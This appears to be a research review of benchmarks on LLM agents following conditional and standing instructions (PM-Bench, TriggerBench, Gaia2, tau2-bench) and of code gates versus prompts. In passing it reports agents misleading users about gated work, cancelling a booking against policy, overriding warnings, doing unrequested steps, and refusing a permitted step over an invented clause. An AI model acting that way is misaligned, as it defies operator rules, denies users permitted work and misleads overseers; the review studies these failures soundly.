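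The coding study contains more direct evidence against a general bias toward action. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents 150 bugs for which a weaker model had written a fix that didn't work. With only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 71% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. Both left broken code unchanged more often than they had left working code unchanged. The two tests don't use exactly the same bugs, so the size of the difference isn't reliable, but we would expect the opposite if the agents had a general bias toward editing. They may have seen signs of a recent fix and assumed that it worked. The instruction with the explicit do-nothing branch, which had helped a lot when the bug was gone, raised the share of broken code left unchanged to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 94% for GPT-5.4 mini.

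## What happens when the condition may come true only later?

Agents often miss when a standing instruction applies, and reminders that help them notice can also make them act when they shouldn't. In PM-Bench, a simulated week of tasks to do later, the best of the original 64 runs scored 79%. Models rarely caught cues they had to look for. Few published results cover the strongest models of late 2026.

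### What a standing instruction adds

Suppose it is 12°C at noon when a user tells an agent, "If the temperature drops below 10°C, set the heating to 22°C." The agent then spends the afternoon answering emails. To carry out the instruction, it must remember it, notice or check for the temperature drop, and set the heating once. If the user cancels the instruction, the agent must no longer act on it.

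An agent goes through the five steps for an ordinary conditional as soon as it gets the request, but for a standing instruction it has to start them later, when its current task may have nothing to do with heating. A model also does nothing between calls, so the harness has to start it again, for instance with a timer or a message that something has changed.

The correct action now depends on the status of the instruction as well as the runtime state. At 9°C, the agent should set the heating if the instruction is still pending, but do nothing if it has already acted or the user has cancelled the instruction. In the notation of the first section, f(s) becomes f(s, m), where m is the status of the instruction, which can be pending, done or cancelled. The agent can read the temperature from a thermometer, but it may have to work out m from its own history.

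Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to remember to act at a future cue. The cue can be an event, such as seeing a postbox, or a time, such as 9 p.m. Retrospective memory is the ability to recall something from the past, such as the answer to a question. Someone who knows they have a letter to post can still forget to post it when they walk past the postbox.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a psychological model with four phases: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it at the right moment and carrying it out. The paper also cites evidence that people sometimes carry out an intention again after they have already completed it.

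### How PM-Bench works

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board-game test that psychologists use to study how aging and illness affect prospective memory. The agent goes through seven days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue. It can also choose actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with lures, which are never due. The week includes 74 lures.

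The week has 83 tasks, and the benchmark scores the 81 that aren't cancelled. Three features make some of them harder:

- Fifteen tasks have cues that don't appear in the scene, such as a new form on an appointment portal. The agent sees such a cue only if it queries the right one of 11 channels, which include email, a bank balance and the clock.
- Seven tasks have a cue that comes on a later day than the instruction.
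- Eleven updates change earlier instructions. Six reschedule a task, three replace its details and two cancel it.

In one example, the agent has to pick up a replacement filter when a hardware counter clears. An update then changes the condition to the arrival of a text message, so an agent that acts when the counter clears is wrong.

Liu and Gabriel checked that a program monitoring every necessary channel can complete all the tasks on time. But some tasks don't need much memory, because the menu names the cue. One menu includes "Take antibiotic at breakfast" while the scene describes breakfast, so an agent could choose correctly even if it had forgotten the instruction.

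### How the score works

At each step, the benchmark compares the set of actions that are due with the set the agent chose. A true positive (TP) is a due action that the agent chose, a false positive (FP) is a chosen action that wasn't due, and a false negative (FN) is a due action that the agent left out. The benchmark adds these up over the week and calculates the set-level F1, or Set-F1:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

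Here is a short example with three steps:

| Step | Due | Chosen | TP | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take antibiotic | Take antibiotic, grab grocery bag | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Send budget note, join call, check in with manager | Send budget note, join call | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are 3, 1 and 1, so the score is 6/(6 + 1 + 1) = 75%.

An agent gets no credit for correctly doing nothing at step 2, so, unlike in WorkBench, an agent that never acts scores 0%. The agent can choose at most eight actions per step, and if it always chose eight, it would score no more than about 22%, even if it caught all 81 tasks.

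### Notes and reminders

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups. The table shows six of these, leaving out two that only changed how a group of agents voted. The first three result columns are percentages, and the last two are totals across all eight models.

| Set-up | Average Set-F1 | Caught, cue on a later day | Caught, after an update | False positives | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
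| Model alone | 60.0 | 44.6 | 37.5 | 199 | 106 |
| Keeps a to-do list | 62.8 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 134 | 118 |
| Can turn on reminders | 65.1 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 178 | 130 |
| Reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 32.1 | 44.4 | 422 | 172 |
| Reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 35.7 | 47.2 | 489 | 203 |
| Coordinator with three helpers | 45.2 | 10.7 | 20.8 | 273 | 1,661 |

The study's abstract attributes the 65.1% to a GPT-5.4 agent, but that figure is the average of all eight models when they could turn on reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest of any run. The other seven models scored between 48.5% and 76.6%.

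A later paper, *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026), moves the tracking of each task's status into code. With this method, small models scored 66% and 70%, which is above an average that includes other small models but well below GPT-5.4's score. The paper mistakenly reports that these small models beat the best published large-model result. DeepSeek-Chat did beat GPT-5.4 with the same method, scoring 82.9%.

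The advantage of optional reminders is also less secure than it looks, because most of it comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 42.0% alone to 71.9% with optional reminders, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the average gain. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list would average 65.0%, slightly ahead of optional reminders at 64.1%.

The to-do list produced the fewest false positives. On tasks whose cue came on a later day, it succeeded 21 times out of 56, compared with 25 for the model alone, but this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the list's design may explain it. The list could hold only five items, with priority for the most urgent, and it identified tasks by menu labels that the benchmark reshuffled every day.

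The reminders only prompted the agent to consider checking certain channels, without indicating that a task was due. When they came automatically, they more than doubled the number of false positives, and the average score fell below that of the model alone. Prompting a model to check whether anything needs doing may also make it more likely to conclude that something does.

### Cues that the agent has to look for

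The models working alone caught 46% of the 24 tasks that required checking the clock. On the 15 tasks that depended on other hidden channels, the published rates for each channel imply that the eight models caught only 4 of 120 cases. Optional reminders raised this to 12, and reminders every 30 minutes raised it to 19.

The models usually didn't check whether the condition had come true. Working alone, each made about 13 queries over the 80 steps, including checks of the clock. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never queried the channel that showed a library hold.

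Querying more often didn't solve the problem by itself. With three helpers suggesting queries, each model made about 208, yet the coordinators caught only 6 of the 120 tasks. That is less than a quarter of the 880 queries needed to check every channel at every step, so many cues may have gone unseen. Set-F1 doesn't penalize queries, so checking everything makes sense in this benchmark, though it could be expensive in real use.

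Missed channels can't explain most of the low scores. An agent that missed all 15 of these tasks but did everything else perfectly would score 90%. Agents also failed when they had the information. In one run, Qwen3-32B checked the clock when two tasks were due, a routine dose of medication and a task that an update had moved to 11:00, but it chose only the medication.

### Separating the intention from the decision to act

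Bei and colleagues built Pro-Memory, a framework that stores what the agent intends to do separately from the decision about when to do it. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. A later message about revisions is related to the request but doesn't mean the slides are approved. An ordinary memory system, which retrieves whatever resembles the current message, could bring up the request too early.

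Pro-Memory works in four phases, based on the psychological model:

1. It records the goal, any condition, whether the goal is one-off or recurring, and the messages that support it.
2. It keeps the goal pending until there is evidence that it is finished or withdrawn, and links later updates to it.
3. At each step, it compares the goal's history with the latest observation. The model then decides whether to act, wait or look something up, or whether the goal is already finished or withdrawn.
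4. It combines any resulting action with what the agent was already going to do. Once the agent has carried out a one-off action, Pro-Memory removes the goal from the pending list.

In one PM-Bench example, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time, but a later update cancelled the call. The agent with Pro-Memory waited, then proposed nothing when the original time came. Agents with two other memory systems proposed the call too early, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation.

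The table gives Set-F1 scores on PM-Bench in percent, with the best of six other memory methods for each model.

| Model | No added memory | Best other method | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 73 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 65 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 69 | 70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52 | 71 | 76 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 72 | 71 |

Pro-Memory raised the average from 48% to 73%, and for some models it reduced both kinds of error. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 52 tasks on time instead of 39, and its false alarms fell from 46 to 6.

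Pro-Memory's advantage over the best other methods is much less certain. Its scores in the table for the two Claude models include the effect of an optional feature that learns from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, which the other methods didn't receive. In repeated runs on three models, Pro-Memory led the strongest other method by an average of 3.9 points with this feature and 1.9 points without it.

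It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from remembering the intentions. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending goals at every new event, the score fell by only about 2 points for each Claude model, equivalent to two or three tasks. The menu may have made up for some of the loss by listing the possible actions. Removing the links between goals and their supporting messages hurt performance more, at least for Haiku, which lost 8.5 points and had more than twice as many false alarms.

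Bei and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for all five models, so these scores probably understate what the models could do. GPT-5.4 scored higher in the original study with only optional reminders.

### When the risk has already passed

An agent that has learned to watch for a risk may keep warning about it after it has gone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, tested this with matched conversations. In one, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and later says they have arrived. The model should remind them to take the cello. There are three versions of such cases:

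- In the live version, the risk still exists, so the model should speak up.
- In the distracted version, the risk still exists, but the user's last message also contains an unrelated request, such as a question about buying flowers.
- In the resolved version, the risk has gone, for instance because the driver has already mentioned the cello, so the model shouldn't give a reminder.

The benchmark has 1,265 cases based on 488 scenarios. The model doesn't use tools. It only has to write the right reply, and GPT-4o grades it. The table shows the percentage of correct replies for a selection of the models.

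| Model | Live | Distracted | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98 | 92 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90 | 65 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 93 | 64 | 63 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 69 | 36 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 37 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 22 | 83 |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning rarely missed a live risk, but it gave an unnecessary reminder in 56% of resolved cases. GPT-4o missed over a third of live risks and most of the distracted ones, though it rarely gave an unnecessary reminder.

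This trade-off is hard to see in the overall scores, 83% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for GPT-4o, because only 289 of the cases are resolved. A model that always gave the relevant reminder would score 77% overall, higher than every model tested except GPT-5.2 with medium or high reasoning.

GPT-5.2 gave unnecessary reminders as often without reasoning as with it, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may fall into a habit of always reminding. High reasoning raised the model's score on distracted cases by 27 points without lowering its score on resolved ones, so it made the model better at the task overall.

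The instructions may have encouraged the unnecessary reminders, because the standing prompt for everyday scenarios told models that a reminder "is better than letting the user forget". Outside the test, an unnecessary reminder about a cello does much less harm than losing the cello, so a model that leans toward reminding may be making the right choice. An agent that can send money or delete files has more reason to hold back.

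Zhang and colleagues tested different prompts on a sample of 260 cases. Telling GPT-4o to be extremely vigilant raised its score from 60% to 88% on live cases and from 19% to 65% on distracted ones, but lowered it from 88% to 53% on resolved ones. Warning GPT-5.2 against false alarms raised its score from 42% to 55% on resolved cases, but lowered it from 92% to 57% on distracted ones. AgentAbstain found a similar trade-off when researchers told agents to look for reasons to stop.

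### Stated rules and long conversations

Most users in TriggerBench mention a fact without asking for a reminder, and the model has to realize that the fact will matter later. Standing instructions are usually more explicit, so a more relevant test is the one in which Zhang and colleagues added wording such as "please give me a heads-up" without revealing what the cue would be. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy in percent.

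| What the model has to track | Live, implied | Live, explicit | Distracted, implied | Distracted, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A situation, such as a cello in a trunk | 57 | 100 | 25 | 60 |
| A time | 59 | 81 | 35 | 51 |
| A rule | 96 | 99 | 65 | 87 |
| An interrupted task | 96 | 98 | 23 | 73 |

An explicit request helped in every case, but a distracting question still caused many failures. An agent may answer that question without following the earlier instruction.

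The rules group includes if-then rules, limits such as "no takeout order over $50", and rules that allow one thing only after another has happened. Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate score for if-then rules. When a rule didn't apply, GPT-4.1 correctly stayed silent 78% of the time, with or without an explicit request.

Models probably did well on rules because the cue tends to repeat words from the rule. A request to order an $85 sushi platter is easy to connect to a limit on takeout orders, but nothing in "We've arrived" suggests a cello. Only 5% of cues in the rules group shared no significant words with the earlier statement, compared with at least 94% for situations, times and interrupted tasks.

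The difference grows in long conversations. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still gave about 90% of the reminders that depended on rules, but its overall reminder rate fell from over 90%, when the conversation contained only the relevant messages, to below 40%. When Zhang and colleagues asked it directly about the earlier fact, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even at 100,000 tokens. The model could still retrieve the information, but didn't connect it with the cue.

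GPT-5.2 with high reasoning held up better. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations from about 2,500 tokens to 40,000, its score fell from 98% to 93% on live cases and from 92% to 78% on distracted ones.

Hard work between the instruction and the cue may also make a model less likely to follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen3 reasoning model solve a competition mathematics problem between the two. The model then gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after the problems that took the least reasoning (around 3,000 tokens) and 40% after those that took the most (around 50,000).

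They also argue that failing to solve the problem leaves the model with less spare capacity. Among attempts with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the reminder 47% of the time after a correct solution and 38% after a wrong one. That gap is only about 1.8 times its standard error, so the evidence for this second claim is weak.

### When time passes while the agent thinks

In PM-Bench, time stops until the agent has chosen, but an agent in real use can recognize the right moment and still act too late. The Gaia2 benchmark (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in a simulated smartphone with apps such as messages, email and calendar. *ARE* (2025), the earlier report on the benchmark and its software, emphasizes that time flows continuously in every scenario.

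Two of its task groups contain standing instructions. In a timed example, the agent messages colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. In an event-driven example, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and must update the calendar if she suggests another property or time. The software alerts the agent to important events, so the agent doesn't always have to check for them.

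GPT-5 with high reasoning passed 40.4% of the event-driven tasks and none of the timed ones. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 38.1% and 8.1%, respectively. When Froger and colleagues removed the time models spent generating text, the scores on timed tasks rose to 34.4% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 had therefore failed the timed tasks largely because it was too slow. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 passed 5.2% of the timed tasks even with generation time included, but only 19.2% of the event-driven ones.

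Most timed tasks still failed without the delay. These tasks also require searching and several actions, so timing doesn't explain all the failures. Some tasks require actions at almost the same moment, which the harness couldn't perform because it made one call at a time.

These models are all from 2025, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists no submissions after September of that year. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, so GPT-5's score of zero is weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

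### Waiting without giving up

An agent whose only job is to watch for something can fail by announcing it too early or by giving up. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on simulated websites, such as applying for a job if a new listing mentions a certain skill. In 20 of the tasks the condition never comes true, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out, normally after ten minutes.

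Some of the conditions are relative. An agent asked to report when a post gets 100 more likes has to remember how many it had at the start, whereas it can tell whether a post has reached 100 likes from the current page alone.

Maldaner and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with low reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3.5 model. Each model had a tool that either paused the agent for a set time between checks or monitored the page and woke the agent when the condition seemed to be met. The agents completed between 46% and 75% of the tasks, depending on the model and tool.

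When an agent sleeps between checks, frequent checks cost more, but long gaps delay its response. The tool that watches the page avoids much of this trade-off. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69% of them with that tool and 56% with sleeping. Using the tool also cost about a tenth as much ($0.48 against $4.65).

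## Should the condition be shown to the model or enforced outside it?

If a program can tell from stored data whether a condition is met, enforcing the condition outside the model prevents violations that still occur when the model is only shown the condition. This works only if the program has the right rule and data. If the condition needs interpretation, putting an accurate record in the prompt has worked at least as well as enforcement. The choice matters less for models that reason before they act.

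### Four ways to use the same state

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) make the most direct comparison in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They gave agents a procurement project with steps such as obtaining an insurance certificate or ordering equipment. Some steps have to wait for others. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a finished step. The agent should carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete, and repeat it only if the user explicitly orders a redo.

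The agents worked in one of four set-ups:

- **Transcript only.** The agent has the project plan and the conversation, and works out the status of each step itself.
- **Checklist.** Every message comes with an accurate list of the steps and their status.
- **Directive.** A program tracks the status and adds a line to each request, for instance that the step is already done and the agent shouldn't redo it. The agent can ignore this line.
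- **Gate.** The agent gets the same directive, and the program also refuses any action that conflicts with the status of the step.

In the directive and gate set-ups, the model first converts the plan into data for the program, and a separate call to the model works out which step each message refers to. Either can go wrong. The checklist avoids both risks because it comes from the software that generated the project.

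Some commercial products work much like the directive set-up. In Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents, conditions run as code before the prompt reaches the model. In one example from Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern*, if the order is at most 60 days old, the model receives only an instruction to offer a return. Otherwise, it receives only an instruction to explain that the return period has expired. A script can also make an action available only under a certain condition, which is closer to a gate.

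The model can't choose the wrong branch in such a script, but the stored value can still be out of date. In another of Salesforce's examples, the script looks up the customer's order only if it has no order summary yet. This saves time, but if the order changes later in the conversation, the script will keep using the old summary.

### A finished step comes up again

In one project, the agent obtained the insurance certificate at message 15 and recorded this in a line with the step's completion code and the work-order number from the user's message. At message 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number. Under the plan, each step happens only once, so the agent should have confirmed that the certificate had already been obtained and done nothing more.

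With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, repeated the step. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still repeated it. With the directive, it replied that the step was complete and did nothing. It also did nothing in the gate set-up, so the gate had no action to block.

The agent with the checklist read the right value and acted against it, while the agent with only the transcript usually failed earlier. Zhang and colleagues examined 52 such cases, in which the agent repeated a completed step. In 42 of them, the reply never mentioned that the step was done. The agent confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether the step was still needed.

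### How often each set-up succeeded

A project counts as a success only if the agent handles every request correctly. The table shows the percentage of projects that succeeded. Projects have ten steps, except in the last column, where they have 15. Each figure comes from 128 projects.

| Set-up | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, lenient scoring | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
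| Transcript only | 38 | 50 | 80 | 32 |
| Checklist | 55 | 79 | 80 | 36 |
| Directive | 84 | 90 | 88 | 75 |
| Gate | 98 | 98 | 95 | 97 |

Counting only perfect projects as successes magnifies small differences in accuracy on individual messages. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B handled 91.0% of messages correctly from the transcript alone and 99.9% with the gate.

The 98% result with the gate is weak evidence of the agent's own ability. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that remembers nothing and tries to carry out every request, and it completed 99% of projects behind the gate.

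The checklist's success rate is 55% under the main scoring and 79% under the lenient scoring. The two differ on replies in which the agent declines to repeat a step but includes the completion code and the new work-order number in its refusal. The main scoring counts these replies as carrying out the step, because under the plan such a line books the work, and the lenient scoring doesn't. If real software acted on every such line, the main scoring would be the right one.

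A version of the test with tool calls avoids this ambiguity. In 50 projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded 34% of the time with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with the gate. The checklist reduced the number of repeated steps from 39 to 2, so the insurance example isn't typical of agents that act through tools. Most of the remaining errors were steps that the agent took too early or that nobody had requested. The checklist showed which steps were still waiting for others, so the agent had the information to avoid acting too early.

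How well directives work also depends on where they appear. Zhang and colleagues normally added them to the user's message. When they moved them to the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions, success fell from 84% to 39%. Even with the gate, which can block a wrong step but can't make the agent take the right one, success fell from 98% to 66%.

### What changes when the model reasons

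When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, its success rate with the transcript alone rose from 38% to 80%. The gate's lead over the transcript shrank from 60 percentage points to 15, and its lead over the directive was no longer statistically significant. The checklist still helped in projects with 15 steps and more dependencies, raising success from 63% to 88%.

But reasoning helped with the transcript only when the plan stated that each step happens once. In an earlier version of the test without that sentence, Qwen3-235B scored 29% with reasoning and 27% without. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 projects from the transcript with reasoning but without the sentence, and all 32 with both. The coding agents that needlessly edited code after someone had already fixed the bug also did much better once their instructions included what to do if the bug was gone. It makes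 sense to try stating the missing rule first, because that takes much less work than building a gate.

Reasoning also caused some new errors. In nine cases, Qwen3-235B refused to carry out a permitted step because it had invented a clause under which the project had been terminated. The gate couldn't correct this because the agent hadn't attempted anything for it to block.

### Why did the agent's own notes beat an accurate checklist?

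Zhang and colleagues also had the agent keep its own ledger by writing a line whenever the status of a step changed. The harness showed the agent this ledger with every message but didn't check it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B completed 70% of the ten-step projects with its own ledger, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. On 15-step projects, it completed 79% with the ledger and 59% with the checklist. The researchers suggest that writing down a status influences the agent's behavior more than reading one.

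To see what the agent relies on, they replayed messages about finished steps and changed one thing at a time. The agent with only the transcript repeated the step in 21% of replays. Erasing its earlier reply raised this to 79%, which is partly to be expected because the reply was the main evidence that the step had happened. Rewriting the reply as ordinary prose is a better test because it keeps the information and removes only the line with the code. This raised the rate from 21% to 36%, which suggests that the agent gives extra weight to its own formal record.

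Still, the case for self-written notes is weaker than the headline scores suggest. Under lenient scoring, the ledger leads by only 81% to 79% for ten steps and 80% to 77% for 15. The ledger may simply give the agent another place to write a step's code, making it less likely to book the work by accident while declining it. The agent also ignored its own notes in 44 of 46 repeats, where the ledger already listed the step as done.

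### How the gate goes wrong

A gate can block correct actions when its data is wrong. Across ten settings and 1,280 projects, Qwen3-235B with the gate left out 68 steps that it should have carried out. In 35 of these cases, the program had wrongly marked the step as blocked, for example because the step was still waiting for another that the user had cancelled. A simple consistency check flagged every project in which this happened, so a developer could switch the gate off for those projects and rely on directives instead.

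Misunderstood requests caused more failures. In the main test, the call that matches messages to steps was almost never wrong. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword the requests, so that "place the main equipment order" might become "the major equipment acquisition". Matching accuracy fell only from 100% to about 98%, but the success rates of both set-ups that relied on this matching fell sharply. The table gives the results in percent for 64 projects with 15 steps.

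| Set-up | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 41 | 50 |
| Checklist | 62 | 61 |
| Directive | 92 | 58 |
| Gate | 100 | 78 |

When the program matches a request to the wrong step, it may send the agent a message that the work is already done. An agent that follows this message then skips a step the user still needs. The agent with only the transcript could usually understand the same request, so the program introduced an error that the model wouldn't have made alone.

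A gate can also lead the agent to mislead the user. Qwen3.6-35B learned of the gate's refusal only with the next message, and in 70 of 86 refusals its reply to the user read as though it had done the work. Telling the agent about the refusal before it replied eliminated the problem.

A gate can permit an action that the user didn't ask for. In the version with tools, when Qwen3.6-35B was asked for a blocked step, it sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites and then the step itself. The gate allowed each action because it was valid at that moment. A stricter gate that also blocked unrequested steps raised success from 88% to 96%, though with 50 projects this difference could be due to chance.

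### Enforcing an airline's policy

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark they hadn't built. The airline's booking tools don't check its cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, converted the policy into 16 rules that a program could check against the database. All the agents also had the policy in their prompts. The table shows results for 100 attempts in each set-up.

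| Set-up | Tasks passed | Attempts with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Relevant state and rules shown with each record | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning, which the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The gate clearly helped, but showing the state helped almost as much, and the differences between the last three pass rates are well within the margin of error. Unlike showing the state, the gate guaranteed that no change would break one of its rules. Agents that received a warning repeated the forbidden call nine times, and eight of those calls still broke a rule. In one case, the agent cancelled an ineligible booking as a goodwill gesture because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

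The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of attempts without it and 75.5% with it. The model tried to make a forbidden change in only 3.5% of attempts, versus 24% for the larger model. Most of its mistakes were permitted changes with incorrect details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, which the gate's rules couldn't catch. The smaller model is also newer and did far better without the gate, so this comparison doesn't show that gates help larger models more.

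The gate blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, but the researchers had used those solutions to refine its rules. When they had a model convert the policy again without the refinements, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. Most of these errors came from variation between conversions, so a company that generates its rules this way can't assume one good result will repeat.

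*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found a similar benefit from four hand-written checks, which raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost identical in a larger repeat. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that gain is less certain (95% interval: 0.4 to 20.8 points). In one task, the customer lies about when they booked. Agents without the checks passed it at most once in 16 attempts, while those with the checks passed all 16 times because the program read the booking time from the database.

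Hand-written rules can be wrong too. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage check was right only 2 of 42 times. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all the improvement to the cancellation check, but removing it from a set of five lowered the score by only 2 points, so its contribution is less clear than they suggest. Extra checks didn't help in the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes.

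### When the condition is a matter of judgment

Zhang and colleagues also tried the set-ups on PM-Bench, which simulates a week of tasks to be done later. A program can easily record whether a task is done or cancelled, but whether it is due now often depends on recognizing a cue in a written scene. The researchers had a model build a record of the tasks and what would trigger each one. For the directives, a separate call to the model judged which tasks were due. The table gives Set-F1 scores in percent, averaged over four runs.

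| Set-up | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No added record | 67 | 63 |
| Agent's own to-do list | 71 | 66 |
| Record shown | 77 | 72 |
| Directive | 71 | 72 |
| Gate that refuses tasks it judges not to be due | 70 | 55 |
| Gate that refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 72 | 66 |

Showing the record worked best for Qwen3-235B and tied with the directive for Qwen3.6-35B. It also beat the agent's own list, the reverse of the result in the procurement projects. The record had the advantage of including changes to the tasks that the agent's list could miss.

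The stricter gate did badly with Qwen3.6-35B because the call that judged which tasks were due found only 37% of them. The gate refused about 21 choices per run, including about 17 correct choices. Limiting the gate to finished and cancelled tasks avoided most of this harm, but the gate then had little to prevent. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the small differences may not carry over to other tasks.

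The record didn't make the agents look for hidden cues. Qwen3-235B still missed all 15 tasks that depended on channels other than the clock. Directives reminding it to check doubled its queries and reduced missed tasks, but led to more false alarms.

### Letting a model interpret and code decide

A system can also use a model to interpret the request and code to apply the rules. Liu and colleagues at Tencent did this in their game coach, with a method called State-Grounded Conditioning. A model extracts what the player is asking for, and code compares it with what the player owns. Other parts of the system fetch the player's current state early and track past recommendations so that the coach doesn't repeat them.

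Human annotators judged whether the coach's replies fitted the player's current state in 200 sessions, with about five scored replies per session. With an ordinary tool-using agent, every reply was right in 26.5% of sessions. Fetching the state early raised this to 46.5%, comparing requests with possessions raised it to 56.5%, and tracking past recommendations raised it to 83.5%. The full system also started its replies sooner, after 1.5 seconds on average instead of 6.1.

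The developer ran this test on its own product, and the ordinary agent didn't get the same product-specific tuning, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The researchers also added the parts in only one order, so the individual gains don't show how much each part would contribute alone. Liu and colleagues estimate that the rules also need roughly one engineer-week of upkeep per month.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that checks an agent's actions with both code and a second model. Code checks facts from tool results, such as dates and amounts. The second model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer actually asked for a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and can revise its action up to twice. The next attempt then goes through unchecked, so JevAct doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet the condition.

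In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, JevAct also checks whether the agent has tried the required troubleshooting steps before giving up. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points. It rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the airline tasks, four of the six agents improved on this measure and two got worse.

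The study also tested parts of the system separately, with GPT-4.1 making one attempt at each airline task:

| Check before each change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Code and second model | 72% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Second model only | 57% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking | 50% |

Code accounts for most of the gain here. With 50 tasks, the difference between 72% and 68% is two tasks. The last row suggests that GPT-4.1 needed a valid objection, not just another attempt. But for another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full system did. In telecom, the improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer.

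### Can a program decide the condition?

These results suggest a distinction between conditions that a program can decide from stored data, such as whether a loan is below a balance, and conditions that need interpretation, such as whether a forecast looks risky. Many written rules are of the first kind. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, judged that a program could enforce 74% of the rules in three agent benchmarks, including 42 of 51 in τ²-bench. *PROBE* (2026) uses code to check 16 of its 20 airline policies and brings in a language model for the other four, for example to check whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change.

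Some rules combine conditions a program can check with conditions that depend on the conversation. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. A program can look up the first three, but the reason has to come from the conversation.

A developer can sometimes make a rule decidable by rewording it. One τ²-bench rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but only because the rule has changed, and it would now turn away a customer who asks for money back after a ruined trip.

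If the distinction is right, making a task depend more on interpretation should hurt a gate more than a checklist. The reworded procurement requests come closest to a controlled test of this, because the wording changed while the steps and rules stayed the same. The gate lost 22 points and the checklist lost one. The gate still had the highest score, so a little interpretation doesn't make enforcement a bad choice. PM-Bench covers the case where the interpretation is wrong most of the time.

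JevAct's telecom results complicate this. The system helped most there, even though its check on giving up relies entirely on interpreting the conversation. This is probably because it sends the agent back only once, so a mistaken objection leads to just one extra attempt, whereas a mistaken refusal on PM-Bench could make the agent miss a task. Checks that need interpretation may therefore work better as advice. The airline agents that overrode their warnings give us a good reason to enforce decidable rules.

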